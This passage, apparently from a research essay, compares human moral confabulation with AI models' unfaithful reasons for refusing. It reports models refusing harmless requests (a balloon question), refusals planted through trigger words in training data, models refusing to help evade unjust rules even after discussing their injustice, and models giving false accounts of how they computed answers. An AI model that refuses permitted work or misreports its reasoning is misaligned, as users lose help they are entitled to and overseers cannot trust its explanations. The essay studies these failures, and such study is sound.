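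Even so, the stockings and the teacher are good examples of people reporting false causes without being in any unusual state of mind. Nisbett and Wilson come closest to morality when they discuss Latané and Darley's research on emergencies. People are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present, yet participants persistently denied that the others had influenced them. That research examined behavior rather than judgment. If people explain moral judgments the way they explain intelligence ratings, they should usually identify the cause correctly when it is morally relevant, such as an injury or a broken promise. They should go wrong when the cause is irrelevant, because nobody thinks to mention it.

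### Arguing for the opposite answer

Researchers can also get false explanations by secretly changing people's answers. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment of this kind. Participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had, which can't be why they chose the other one. Researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that others have replicated it in a variety of areas.

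Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the method on moral opinions. They approached people walking through a park, and 160 agreed to fill in a survey, rating 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether it can be permissible to harm the innocent. The rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether it is right to hide illegal immigrants.

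The researchers lightly glued a slip of paper with some of the statements on it over the first page on a clipboard. When a participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions of the statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the state ought to forbid mass surveillance of e-mail now seemed to have agreed that the state ought to permit it. The researcher then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had changed meaning.

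Excluding neutral ratings and failed tricks, a little over half of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Many then defended the new position. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the participants' original answers. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

These people missed reversals even of answers they seemed to care about. When they missed a reversal, their original answer had been, on average, more than two points from neutral. They missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing than anyone else, but politically active people noticed more often when the statements were about current issues.

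People who opposed surveillance a few minutes earlier can't have done so because of an argument for it, so that argument is a false explanation of their original answer. But many of them may have known good arguments on both sides. They saw their own mark next to a statement, heard the researcher confirm it with "so you do agree that...", and gave the arguments for that side. Trusting the sheet was reasonable, since misreading a form is far more common than a form changing after it is filled in. The experiment shows that people can sincerely and fluently defend a moral position that they didn't reach by those arguments, or at all, but it can't show how often they misexplain opinions that nobody has tampered with.

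The finding probably generalizes best to surveys and to arguments over complicated public questions. Few people who had just condemned Julie and Mark would probably go on to defend them because a statement on a survey had been reversed. The result fits the post hoc reasoning link of Haidt's model, in which people make up reasons after judging. But Hall and colleagues also use it against intuitionists, arguing that if gut feelings had produced the original ratings, the reversed statements should have felt wrong.

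### A hypnotic trigger

The hypnosis study described near the start is the human experiment most like the dismissal letter, because in both cases a morally irrelevant word affects the judgment. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised participants to feel disgust at either "take" or "often", and told them to forget the instruction. They analysed only the participants who forgot it, 45 out of 64 in the first experiment and 63 out of 94 in the second. Participants rated how wrong various acts were by marking a line, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100. The trigger word raised the average rating from 64.7 to 73.9 in the first experiment, and from 69.6 to 73.4 in the second. The second difference was significant on one statistical test but not on another.

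The second experiment also included a story in which nobody did anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative in charge of scheduling discussions, "often picks" topics that appeal to both professors and students, or, in the other version, "tries to take" such topics. Wheatley and Haidt expected people to overrule their disgust in this case. On average, participants rated the wrongness of Dan's behavior at 14 out of 100 when the story contained the trigger word and 2.7 when it didn't.

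Some participants came up with grounds for condemning him. One wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something." Another called him a "popularity-seeking snob." Others couldn't think of anything and wrote comments such as "I don't know [why it's wrong], it just is." The same trigger led some people to confabulate and left others dumbfounded, which suggests the two are related. Someone who looks for a reason and finds a plausible one will sound sensible, even if that reason played no part in the verdict.

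One participant who did remember the instruction said that the word still caused disgust, and that they would wonder why and "then make up a reason to be disgusted."

These comments are a very clear case of people misreporting why they judged, because the researchers had planted the cause. But the effect on ratings of Dan is small. The average of 14 is still close to "not at all morally wrong". Only about half of the 63 participants read his story with their trigger word in it, so a few harsh ratings could account for that average. Wheatley and Haidt quote a few comments but don't count how many people invented reasons. They had also selected volunteers who were unusually easy to hypnotise.

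### Whether disgust really makes people harsher

How far the hypnosis results generalize depends partly on whether disgust from an unrelated source affects moral judgment outside hypnosis. *Pollution and Purity in Moral and Political Judgment* describes the view that disgust is an amplifier, making wrong acts seem more wrong. Dan's case requires the stronger claim that disgust can make an innocent act seem wrong. Other researchers tested the amplifier view with foul smells, disgusting film clips and dirty rooms, and some early experiments found harsher judgments.

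Later evidence that disgust makes moral judgments harsher is much weaker. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished experiments in which researchers induced disgust unrelated to the act people were judging. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 of a standard deviation, about half of what researchers usually call a small effect. The effect disappeared when they corrected for publication bias, which arises because experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published.

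Individual experiments have also failed to replicate. A well-known 2011 study reported that people who drank something bitter judged moral offences more harshly. Ghelfi and colleagues reported in 2020 that 11 teams repeated the study with more than 1,100 people in total and found essentially no effect.

Defenders of the idea sometimes point out that people who are easily disgusted tend to judge more severely. *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, in Emotion Researcher, explains that this is a claim about a lasting trait, not a passing feeling. The trait may go along with severity for many reasons, such as a strict upbringing, and there is very little evidence that a passing feeling has the same effects.

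The hypnosis experiments could still be right. Hypnosis ties the disgust to a word in the story, so people may mistake it for a reaction to the act more easily than they would disgust at a bad smell in the room. But when a small experiment finds an effect that larger experiments on similar questions don't, it is usually safer to believe the larger ones. So the comments about Dan are better as an illustration of confabulation than as evidence that hidden disgust is behind much of everyday moral judgment. Disgust at the act itself, such as what Julie and Mark did, may still affect moral judgment.

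### Principles people follow but can't state

People can also be unaware of why they judged as they did without inventing a reason. The best evidence comes from trolley cases, in which researchers change one feature of a story at a time. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) examined the principles that it is worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act, through physical contact than without it, and as a means to a goal than as a side effect. All three guided people's judgments. According to the abstract, people generally appealed to action and contact when they justified their verdicts, but not to the difference between means and side effects.

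Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, studied the same difference in about 5,000 visitors to a website. Each of their four main stories involved a runaway train that was about to kill five people:

- Denise can turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person. 89% said this was permissible.
- Frank can push a large man off a footbridge into the train's path. 11% said this was permissible.
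- Ned can switch the train onto a loop of track where a heavy man will slow it down, killing him. 56% said this was permissible.
- Oscar can do the same, but a heavy object behind the man will slow the train, so the man's death is only a side effect. 72% said this was permissible.

The Denise and Frank scenarios differ in several ways, including physical contact. The Ned and Oscar scenarios were meant to differ only in whether the man's death is a means or a side effect, so the gap of 16 percentage points between them suggests that some people respond to that distinction.

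The researchers then examined how 597 people who had approved of Denise but not Frank explained the difference. They generously counted an explanation as sufficient if it correctly identified any factual difference between the stories and claimed that it mattered. They set aside 267 people who left the answer blank or added assumptions, such as that a man's body couldn't stop a train. Of the other 330, only 30% gave a sufficient explanation. Those who had read some moral philosophy did better (41%) than those who hadn't (27%).

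The 30% depends a lot on the coding decision to set aside those 267 people. Someone who condemned Frank because she thought the man's body wouldn't stop the train had a good reason, much like the students who didn't believe that Julie and Mark would come to no harm. If the researchers had counted all 267 as having a reason, 61% of the whole group would have passed, though that is too generous, since some of them wrote nothing. Hauser's team suspected that people added assumptions because they couldn't otherwise account for their judgments.

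Only 5.8% of people who saw both the Ned and Oscar stories in one session judged them differently, so the researchers wrote to people who had seen one story and showed them the other, on average about 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 approved of Oscar but not Ned. After exclusions, only 23 explanations remained, and three were sufficient. The researchers had contacted only people whose first answer fitted the expected pattern, so some of the 68 may just have answered inconsistently five months apart and had no hidden principle to report.

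These studies mostly show that people don't know what caused their judgments. Many participants wrote that they couldn't explain their answers or that they had a gut feeling, which is honest. Others said that Denise was right because five lives outweigh one and that Frank was wrong because killing is wrong. Each reason sounds fine alone, but Denise and Frank both kill one person and save five. Such answers come closer to unfaithful reasons, because at least one of the two must be incomplete.

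People may also be unable to state the principle because they aren't applying a moral principle at all. Cushman and Young (2011) found that whether harm is a means or a side effect also changes people's non-moral understanding of events, and their evidence suggests that the distinction affects moral judgments through this change. If people see the death Ned causes as more deliberate, they could condemn him by the ordinary rule against deliberately killing people. If asked why, they might say that he killed a man on purpose, which would be a roughly correct explanation of their judgment.

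It is hard to say how much of this carries over to everyday life, where few people face choices like those in trolley problems. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that children show some of these patterns early on, so the underlying distinctions probably aren't a product of strange thought experiments. The 2006 results are also some of the better evidence that people can give faithful reasons. When the researchers varied action and contact, people's judgments changed, and people then cited those same features. Whether people know why they judged as they did seems to depend a good deal on which feature influenced them.

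### Choosing a principle to fit the verdict

In *Motivated Moral Reasoning*, Ditto, Pizarro and Tannenbaum say that motivated reasoning can change how accountable people think someone is for an act, or which principles they apply to it. Guglielmo reviews theories about the first effect, according to which an early sense that something bad has happened leads people to see more intention or control in whoever did it. For example, Grace might decide that Tom had planned his week off to cause trouble.

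Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, studied the second. Their examples from American politics include conservatives who oppose embryonic stem cell research on the grounds that saving lives can't justify sacrificing innocent ones, but who accept civilian deaths in Iraq for the greater good. These conservatives seem to be picking principles to suit a conclusion, but they might also be drawing the distinction between means and side effects again, since researchers destroy embryos to get the cells, whereas civilian deaths don't help an army win. Telling bias from an unstated principle requires cases that differ only in something people themselves consider irrelevant.

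Race may influence people's moral judgments without appearing in the reasons they give. Researchers asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter in deciding whether to harm someone for a greater good, and 87% said that race should not. They then gave 88 students a version of the footbridge story. Half read about sacrificing Tyrone Payton to save 100 members of the New York Philharmonic, and half about sacrificing Chip Ellsworth III to save 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names were meant to suggest that Tyrone was Black and Chip was white. Liberal students were more willing to accept that the greater good justified the death when the victim was Chip. More conservative students showed no reliable difference.

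The researchers found the same pattern among 176 students and members of the public with a simpler story, in which someone throws an injured man off an overcrowded lifeboat and only the injured man's name varies. When asked, 92% of the members of the public said they would have given the same answer if the man had been of another race. Some of them were probably wrong, but not necessarily many, because the effect was an average difference among the more liberal participants.

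To see whether people would defend the double standard, the researchers gave 38 students both versions of the footbridge story. Liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject the sacrifice, and then rejected it for Chip as well. Those who read about Chip first were more accepting of the sacrifice in both versions. So the principle may have begun as a convenient reason, but once people had committed to it, they applied it to the next case even when it led to a verdict they would otherwise have avoided. However, the published statistics seem to count each student's two nearly identical answers as separate evidence, which would make the effect of order look firmer than it is.

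Conservatives also showed a bias when 144 students read about a military attack in Iraq that would foreseeably kill civilians. They were more accepting of an American attack that killed Iraqis than of an Iraqi attack that killed Americans. This is weaker evidence of a double standard because the two sides were also fighting for different causes. Someone who believed the American cause was better could consistently think the American attack was easier to justify.

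In the last experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing words about either patriotism or multiculturalism before reading about the same attacks. The patriotic words made them more accepting of Iraqi deaths (4.17 versus 3.59 on a 7-point scale) but not of American ones. The overall result barely reached statistical significance, and experiments that try to shift opinions with a few hidden words have often failed to replicate.

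Uhlmann and colleagues give the most direct evidence in this report of bias in how people choose principles, but their measure has a gap. It combined ratings of the particular act with agreement with general statements, such as that we should never kill innocent people even if the result is better. A liberal who felt worse about Tyrone's death could lower the combined score without changing her principles much. The lifeboat experiment is still a fair test of whether a name can influence both a moral verdict and its defence. Its result probably generalizes best to politics, where people have sides to protect and several respectable principles to choose from. Someone deciding whether a friend was wrong to break a promise may have less at stake and fewer principles to choose from.

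## Unfaithful reasons in AI refusals and moral judgments

Researchers can test an AI system's reasons in ways they can't test a person's. They can send the same request hundreds of times with one word changed, and the system won't remember the earlier versions. With open models, which anyone can inspect, they can also record what happens inside the network before it writes anything. So it should be easier to learn why an assistant refused to write a letter than why Grace was angry with Tom. But much of the research on models' moral reasons records only the models' statements and choices, which leaves the causes unknown. The studies that measure causes most directly use small or older models.

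### Testing a stated reason

A model's stated reason is faithful only if it reports what produced the answer or refusal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a written chain-of-thought can seem transparent while misleading readers about how the model reached its answer. The text can be sensible and describe the request accurately without having affected the result.

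In the dismissal-letter example, the manager changed the word "leech" and kept the private facts. He could also keep "leech" and remove the employee's name and the dates. If the assistant still refused every time, the private facts weren't necessary for the refusal. They could still be a cause, though, because a refusal can have two causes that are each enough on their own. Suppose a request contains medical records and an insult, and the assistant would refuse because of either one alone. It would still refuse if the records were removed, but if it had cited the records, it would have named a real cause.

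In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tried a test of this kind on quiz questions. Six small open models read short profiles of several films or people, picked one as the answer, and named the option they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. One model's stated reason for ruling out a 1921 film was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death and asked again, the model switched to that film. It kept its original answer when the added sentence was irrelevant, so in this case the stated reason did affect its choice.

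The results over all the questions were mixed. In a run of 387 questions with three of the models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. There was no clear difference when the same three models had six options instead of four. There was also no clear difference with the other three models, though that run may have been too small to detect one.

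About 32% of the models' specific complaints were also wrong, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. These reasons are false, but they aren't necessarily unfaithful. If a model rejected a film because it overlooked the director's name, the complaint that the name was missing would be false but would still accurately describe why the model rejected the film. Similarly, Othello was wrong to think Desdemona had been unfaithful, but that belief was his actual reason for killing her.

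### A wrong account of addition

The best-known case of a model misreporting how it reached an answer involves arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One set of pathways in the network estimated the approximate size of the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the one, then add the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full analysis.

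This does show unfaithfulness, because the researchers had evidence of how the model computed the sum that was independent of what it wrote. The explanation still justified the answer, since carrying the one does give 95. The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately, and picked up the explanation from human writing. In that respect, its explanation resembles those of the people who read the job applicant's file, which were much the same as outsiders' guesses. But this is one kind of sum in one model, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

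*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) may partly explain why models give unfaithful reasons for refusing. The researchers inserted concepts directly into the internal activity of large open models and tested whether the models could detect the change. The models could detect that something unusual had happened, but they couldn't reliably identify the concept and confabulated others in its place. If refusals work the same way, a model might detect that something in a request had triggered a refusal but have to guess what it was. This is speculation, because the experiment didn't involve refusals.

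### Refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon

Some small models give inaccurate explanations when they refuse on moral grounds. In *Refuse without Refusal*, researchers trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on replies that began with a stock refusal. When they asked it how to blow up a balloon, it declined, saying it couldn't provide information on anything that could cause harm or damage. A version trained on explanations without the stock refusal gave cheerful instructions.

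The model that refused probably did not mistake the question for one about explosives, because it went on to urge caution when handling balloons and began a recommendation for anyone who wanted to learn how to blow one up. If it had made that mistake, its reason would have been false but faithful.

The earlier finding that models trained with the stock refusal rely on superficial cues also points to a different cause. In 88 of the 153 harmless requests the researchers examined, a risky-sounding word had the most influence on this model.

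The researchers also planted triggers, much as Wheatley and Haidt did with hypnosis. In one set of training data, they added the stock refusal only to replies to harmful requests that contained the word "shoot". The resulting model helped with 72% of harmless requests containing that word, while models trained without this trigger helped with 88 to 90% of them. Four other words also worked as triggers, some only weakly.

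These results come close to showing an unfaithful moral reason, in which a harmless word triggers a refusal and the model cites a danger that doesn't exist. But the researchers measured the triggers over whole sets of requests and quoted the balloon reply as an illustration. They didn't compare the word that triggered each refusal with the reason the model gave for it. They also trained these models themselves, on just 256 safety examples, so the results are weak evidence of how often a commercial assistant makes this mistake.

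### The reasons models usually give

Models that refuse usually cite ethics, as the balloon model did. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* sorted 3,200 replies from 16 models, each given the same 200 harmful requests. In 77% of cases, the model replied without doing what the user had asked. Of those replies, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the act would do or its illegality. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules and 1% said the model was unable to help. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals.

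The researchers classified the replies by their wording, not by what caused them. Models refuse these requests as a result of training, but that doesn't necessarily make "my guidelines don't allow this" a more accurate reason than one that cites harm. The training may have worked by making the model respond to signs of harm, in which case the harm does produce the refusal. Similarly, a child whose parents taught her not to hit people can truthfully say that she won't hit her brother because it would hurt him.

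Whether the same is true of a model depends on whether its refusals still track harm when the wording changes. This study can't show whether they do, because nearly all of its requests were harmful, so an ethical reason would usually have justified the refusal whether or not it was faithful. Distinguishing a faithful reason from one that merely justifies the refusal requires a harmless request, such as the one about the balloon.

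### Deciding before the first word

The model gave an explanation specific to the request before refusing in only about 3% of the refusals in that study. Usually it refused first and gave any reasons afterwards.

For a chat model that writes no chain-of-thought, this order follows from how it works. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) explains that such a model must decide whether to refuse before it writes its first word, because its first words already begin the reply, such as "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can". This slightly overstates the case, since models sometimes announce a refusal and then do what the user asked, or the reverse (*You Shouldn't Have Asked*). Still, most of the reasons that users read from these models are post hoc. Such reasons can still be true, as in the example of the woman who was angry over her diary.

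The model may even have encoded its grounds for refusing before it starts to write. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals because the model lacks the answer. The researchers built 213 sets of four closely matched requests. In one set, a request might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, another might ask for the private number of a real person, and the other two would be similar requests that the model could properly answer.

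The researchers recorded the activity of six models just before the first word of the reply. A network processes text in a series of steps called layers. The two kinds of refusal shared a strong signal that peaked in the early to middle layers, while the differences between them emerged mainly in the later ones. The similarity between the signals for the two kinds of refusal reached between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies whether the reason is ignorance or safety.

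This resembles Haidt's account of people, in which the verdict comes first and the reasons follow, except that both steps happen before the model writes anything, and the shared signal must already depend on something in the request. If the analysis is right, information about the grounds is available by the time the model begins to explain itself, but the researchers didn't check whether the explanations matched it. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions more generally that finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the information affects what the model does.

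Models that write a chain-of-thought have more opportunity to decide as they write. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four open models of this kind 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Each model wrote five separate chains-of-thought per request and five final replies per chain. The researchers scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

Suppose a model refuses in 15 of 25 replies to one request, spread across five chains of thought. If the written reasoning makes no difference, each chain should lead to a mix of refusals and compliance. If the reasoning determines whether the model refuses, three chains might lead to refusals every time and the other two to compliance every time. The results were much closer to the second pattern. In all four models, replies varied far less once the researchers had fixed the chain of thought. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open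 model from OpenAI, the reasoning almost completely determined whether it refused, though this model refused most of the requests anyway, so there was less variation to explain.

So the written reasoning can affect whether a model refuses. In the newer study, it mattered most where the outcome could go either way, while some requests led to a refusal every time, whatever the model wrote. The result therefore need not conflict with the finding by Cox and colleagues that small models' social verdicts were largely fixed before the models wrote any reasoning.

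An assistant can misreport why it refused even when its written reasoning affected the refusal. In that reasoning, it might first remark on the manager's hostile tone, then discuss privacy and refuse on privacy grounds. The reasoning would have influenced the refusal, but possibly only through the remark about tone.

### Reasons before and after a choice

If models decide on one basis and explain on another, the reasons they write before a choice might differ from those they write after it. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) looked for such a difference using 640 cases like the trolley problem. In each, a self-driving car's brakes fail and a model has to choose which of two groups to save. The groups could differ in size, age, gender, fitness or social status. The models either reasoned step by step and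 then chose, or chose and then explained. Another model sorted their reasons into 16 types, half about consequences, such as saving more lives, and half about duties, such as treating everyone equally.

Models appealed to consequences in about 62% of the reasons they gave after choosing, compared with 53% of the reasons they gave beforehand. The paper describes the earlier reasons as leaning towards duties, which was true in cases about gender, but across all cases they were split almost evenly. The evidence that reasons shifted towards consequences is therefore stronger than the evidence that the earlier reasons favoured duties.

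The choices shifted as well. The models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first, on a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger one). They may have given different reasons because they made different choices. A model that saves one child instead of two elderly men could truthfully cite the years the child has left, which counts as a consequence.

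Samway and colleagues suggest that a model which chooses first relies on associations with traits such as age or occupation, then justifies its choice by the consequences. When models gave their reasons before choosing, those reasons were a better guide to how often they saved the larger group. This suggests that explanations given after the choice are less faithful, but the researchers acknowledge that a correlation can't establish what caused the choices. Changing one trait at a time would be more informative, much as Uhlmann and colleagues changed only the injured man's name in their lifeboat story. If replacing a doctor with an executive changed a model's choice, but the model explained the choice by the number of lives saved, the explanation would be unfaithful.

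The pattern also differs for models trained to reason at length. In five of six comparisons, such a model's reasoning appealed to consequences more than the reasoning of a similar ordinary model told to reason before choosing. So models don't seem to have a general tendency to reason in terms of duties but explain their choices in terms of consequences.

### Lofty reasons for ordinary choices

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, the study that scored 13 models on Kohlberg's stages, compares models' reasons with their choices more directly. The researchers collected more than 600 answers to six dilemmas, including the one about Heinz. Some models paired reasons from the top two stages with choices typical of a lower one. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest mismatches, and the largest models trained to reason at length had the smallest. Across all the models, reasons and choices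 were fairly closely associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers call their explanation "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it. They offer this as a hypothesis and accept that confirming it would require evidence from inside the models.

The mismatch is hard to interpret because choices don't really have stages. Someone could defend either answer to the Heinz dilemma by appealing to law and order or to a universal principle. So a model that gives a principled reason for a conventional choice may be consistent. Even a clear contradiction would show only that the reason doesn't support the choice. That would suggest something else produced the choice, but a person can also reason badly from a principle that really did motivate her.

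There is better evidence that moral concepts inside a model affect its answers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Haidt's moral foundations theory to study 14 open models. They found patterns of internal activity that correspond to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (a concern with purity). When they altered these patterns as the models ran, the models' moral judgments shifted in predictable ways.

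This makes it harder to argue that moral language in these models is only a surface style, since changing something inside the model changes its verdict. It also means that a model's explanation that it objected to an act because the act was unfair could be faithful. But Yu and colleagues didn't test the reasons that models state, so a model could have a working concept of fairness and still cite it when it hadn't affected the verdict.

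### Discussing the injustice and refusing anyway

Models also refuse after discussing a good reason to help, which looks a little like a student still condemning Julie and Mark after running out of arguments. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help getting around rules that don't deserve obedience. In one case, a journalist wanted to evade an authoritarian government's censorship. In others, the rule was absurd or unfairly applied, or the user had a compelling reason to break a normally sound rule. They used an AI judge to remove cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule, then sent the rest to 18 model configurations, including versions of Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1.

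The models refused in 14,650 of 19,430 replies (75.4%). A refusal here is any reply that didn't help the user do what they had asked, even if it offered sympathy, general information or advice about legal channels. The models engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of all replies and 56.5% of refusals. These percentages imply roughly the following counts.

| | Helped | Refused | All replies |
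|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged with the reason against the rule | 2,900 | 8,280 | 11,170 |
| Did not engage with it | 1,890 | 6,370 | 8,260 |
| All replies | 4,780 | 14,650 | 19,430 |

Across all models combined, discussing what was wrong with a rule made very little difference to whether they helped. They did so in about 26% of the replies that discussed it and 23% of those that didn't. Turning on written reasoning didn't make GPT-5.4 more likely to help either. It assisted with 9.7% of these requests with reasoning on and 9.9% with it off.

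Models were more likely to help people evade bad rules than defensible ones, helping with 24.6% of requests compared with 4.2%. The difference was larger for requests that didn't call for independently dangerous knowledge, although models still refused 59.6% of those requests when the rule was bad. Individual models varied a great deal. Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests about bad rules, but also with a third of those about defensible ones.

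None of this shows that the models misreported why they refused. A reply counted as engaging with the reason if it treated the rule's legitimacy as an open question, even if it concluded that the rule was fine. The AI judge that assessed the replies also found engagement more often than human reviewers did, so the true share is probably below 57.5%. A model that agrees a rule is unjust may still have a separate reason not to help, such as the risk that the user will go to prison. The judge found some separate harm in about 70% of the refusals, though it overcounted these too.

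The results suggest that the argument about the rule often doesn't decide whether a model refuses. To test whether the separate harm does, researchers could take a refusal that cites the risk of prison, rewrite the story so that the user no longer faces that risk, and send the request again. If the model then helped, the risk it cited had mattered. If it refused again and cited a new danger, there would be good reason to doubt both explanations.

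## Whether human and AI objections share a structure

An assistant that refuses because of the word "leech" and then cites privacy looks a lot like the hypnotised volunteer who read that Dan "often picks" popular topics and called him a snob. If ordinary people misreport their reasons too, it seems unfair to hold this against the assistant. This is an argument from human precedent, and it has four premises:

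1. People often condemn an act before, and independently of, the reasons they give.
2. The reasons AI systems give for objecting sometimes fail to report what caused the objection.
3. These two failures have the same structure.
4. A failure that AI systems share with ordinary human judgment is no special ground for discounting their objections.

If all four are true, learning that an assistant's reasons are unfaithful doesn't by itself justify taking its objections less seriously than a person's.

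Premise 1 claims that people often condemn an act before they have looked for reasons, and that they often condemn it independently of their reasons. The evidence for the first claim is good, and most of Haidt's critics accept it. The evidence for the second is weaker. Most people who had no reason to condemn Julie and Mark didn't condemn them, and the clearest cases of people misreporting the causes of their judgments come from experiments with hypnosis or doctored surveys. "Sometimes" would be safer than "often" in the second claim. The argument can still work with that change, but the rarer this failure is in humans, the harder it is to call it ordinary.

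Premise 2 is limited to "sometimes", and outside moral questions the evidence for it is strong. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Turpin and others, who gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. Two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often picked B even when it was wrong, and justified the answer without mentioning its position. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the far right did much the same. In a later experiment, researchers put a hint such as "the answer is C" into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem, because a model may leave out the hint and still describe the rest of its working correctly.

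Models also produce rationalisations when the prompt contains no planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compared models' answers to reversed versions of the same question, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. When the two answers contradicted each other, the facts given for them commonly differed too, as if chosen to fit the answer.

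There is less evidence about moral refusals in particular, and we can infer little about commercial assistants from the balloon example. Premise 2 is probably true of commercial assistants too, but only in its modest form.

### What the same structure would mean

Premise 3 could mean that a brain and a language model have similarly arranged parts. In both, one process would produce the verdict, and another, with limited access to the first, would produce an explanation from general knowledge of what good reasons sound like. The premise can't mean that they share a mechanism, because a brain and a language model don't work the same way.

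Some researchers compare models' explanations with human confabulation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests that models' outputs "may exhibit a structural analog of confabulation," because a system built to produce plausible text will produce plausible explanations whether or not they are true. Barez and colleagues compare chain-of-thought with the explanations given by split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. The half that controls speech will explain an action that the other half started, even though it has no access to the cause.

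Barez and colleagues call this analogy speculative. They say they aren't claiming that models think like humans, and they warn against treating models as people. Unlike the argument above, they bring up human confabulation to make readers more suspicious of AI explanations, not more forgiving.

Other papers decline to make the comparison. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) studied how the framing of ethical questions changes activity inside a small open model. It cites Haidt's view that people judge quickly and rationalise afterwards, but makes no claim of "a structural analogy between human moral cognition and LLM activations." Declining to compare mechanisms leaves the weaker version of premise 3 open.

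### Comparing the two cases

Both people and models often reach a verdict before they give their reasons. In people this is an empirical finding with plenty of exceptions, while in an assistant that writes no chain-of-thought it follows almost automatically from how it generates text. The similarity in timing is therefore not very informative. It would be more informative if models that could reason first still settled on a verdict beforehand, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

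Humans and AI systems are more alike in their access to the causes of their own responses. The people who rated the job applicant explained their ratings much as outsiders would have, and Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition by describing the method taught in school. Split-brain patients are a weaker comparison, because the speaking half of the brain has lost its main connection to the cause, whereas the models in Son's study had information about their grounds for refusing that they could have used in their explanations. An ordinary person, who may notice some of what moved her and miss the rest, is probably a better comparison.

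*Coherent Without Grounding* points out that patients who confabulate believe what they say. Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a model believes its explanations, or whether that question makes sense. If confabulation has to be sincere, we can't yet say that models confabulate, only that they produce false explanations in a similar way.

People also fit their reasons to whoever is listening. The students in Royzman's interviews gave up their harm-based reasons when the interviewer ruled harm out, and took them back when the interviewer asked what they really believed. Yu and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which models also changed their moral justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking. The effect was less clear when *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* changed the model's role instead of its audience. Models told to answer as a moral philosopher averaged 5.61 on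 Kohlberg's scale of moral stages, compared with 5.20 when simply asked the question, but the differences between styles of prompt could easily have been due to chance, and the models were already near the top of the scale.

A model's most important audience may be the people who rated its answers during training. Their preferences still shape what it writes to users with quite different preferences. Children also learn from adults which reasons are well received, so the difference is one of degree, but they later meet other people who challenge their reasons.

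Royzman's students kept their verdicts after losing the argument, but they also still expected harm. A model can also keep refusing after it loses an argument, and it may or may not still have a reason to refuse.

The remaining comparison is whether reasoning can change a verdict. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five recent models 100 moral scenarios, with written reasoning on and then off (or, for one model, at a minimum). Each model answered each scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also chose a label, such as utilitarian or deontological, for the ethical theory behind each answer.

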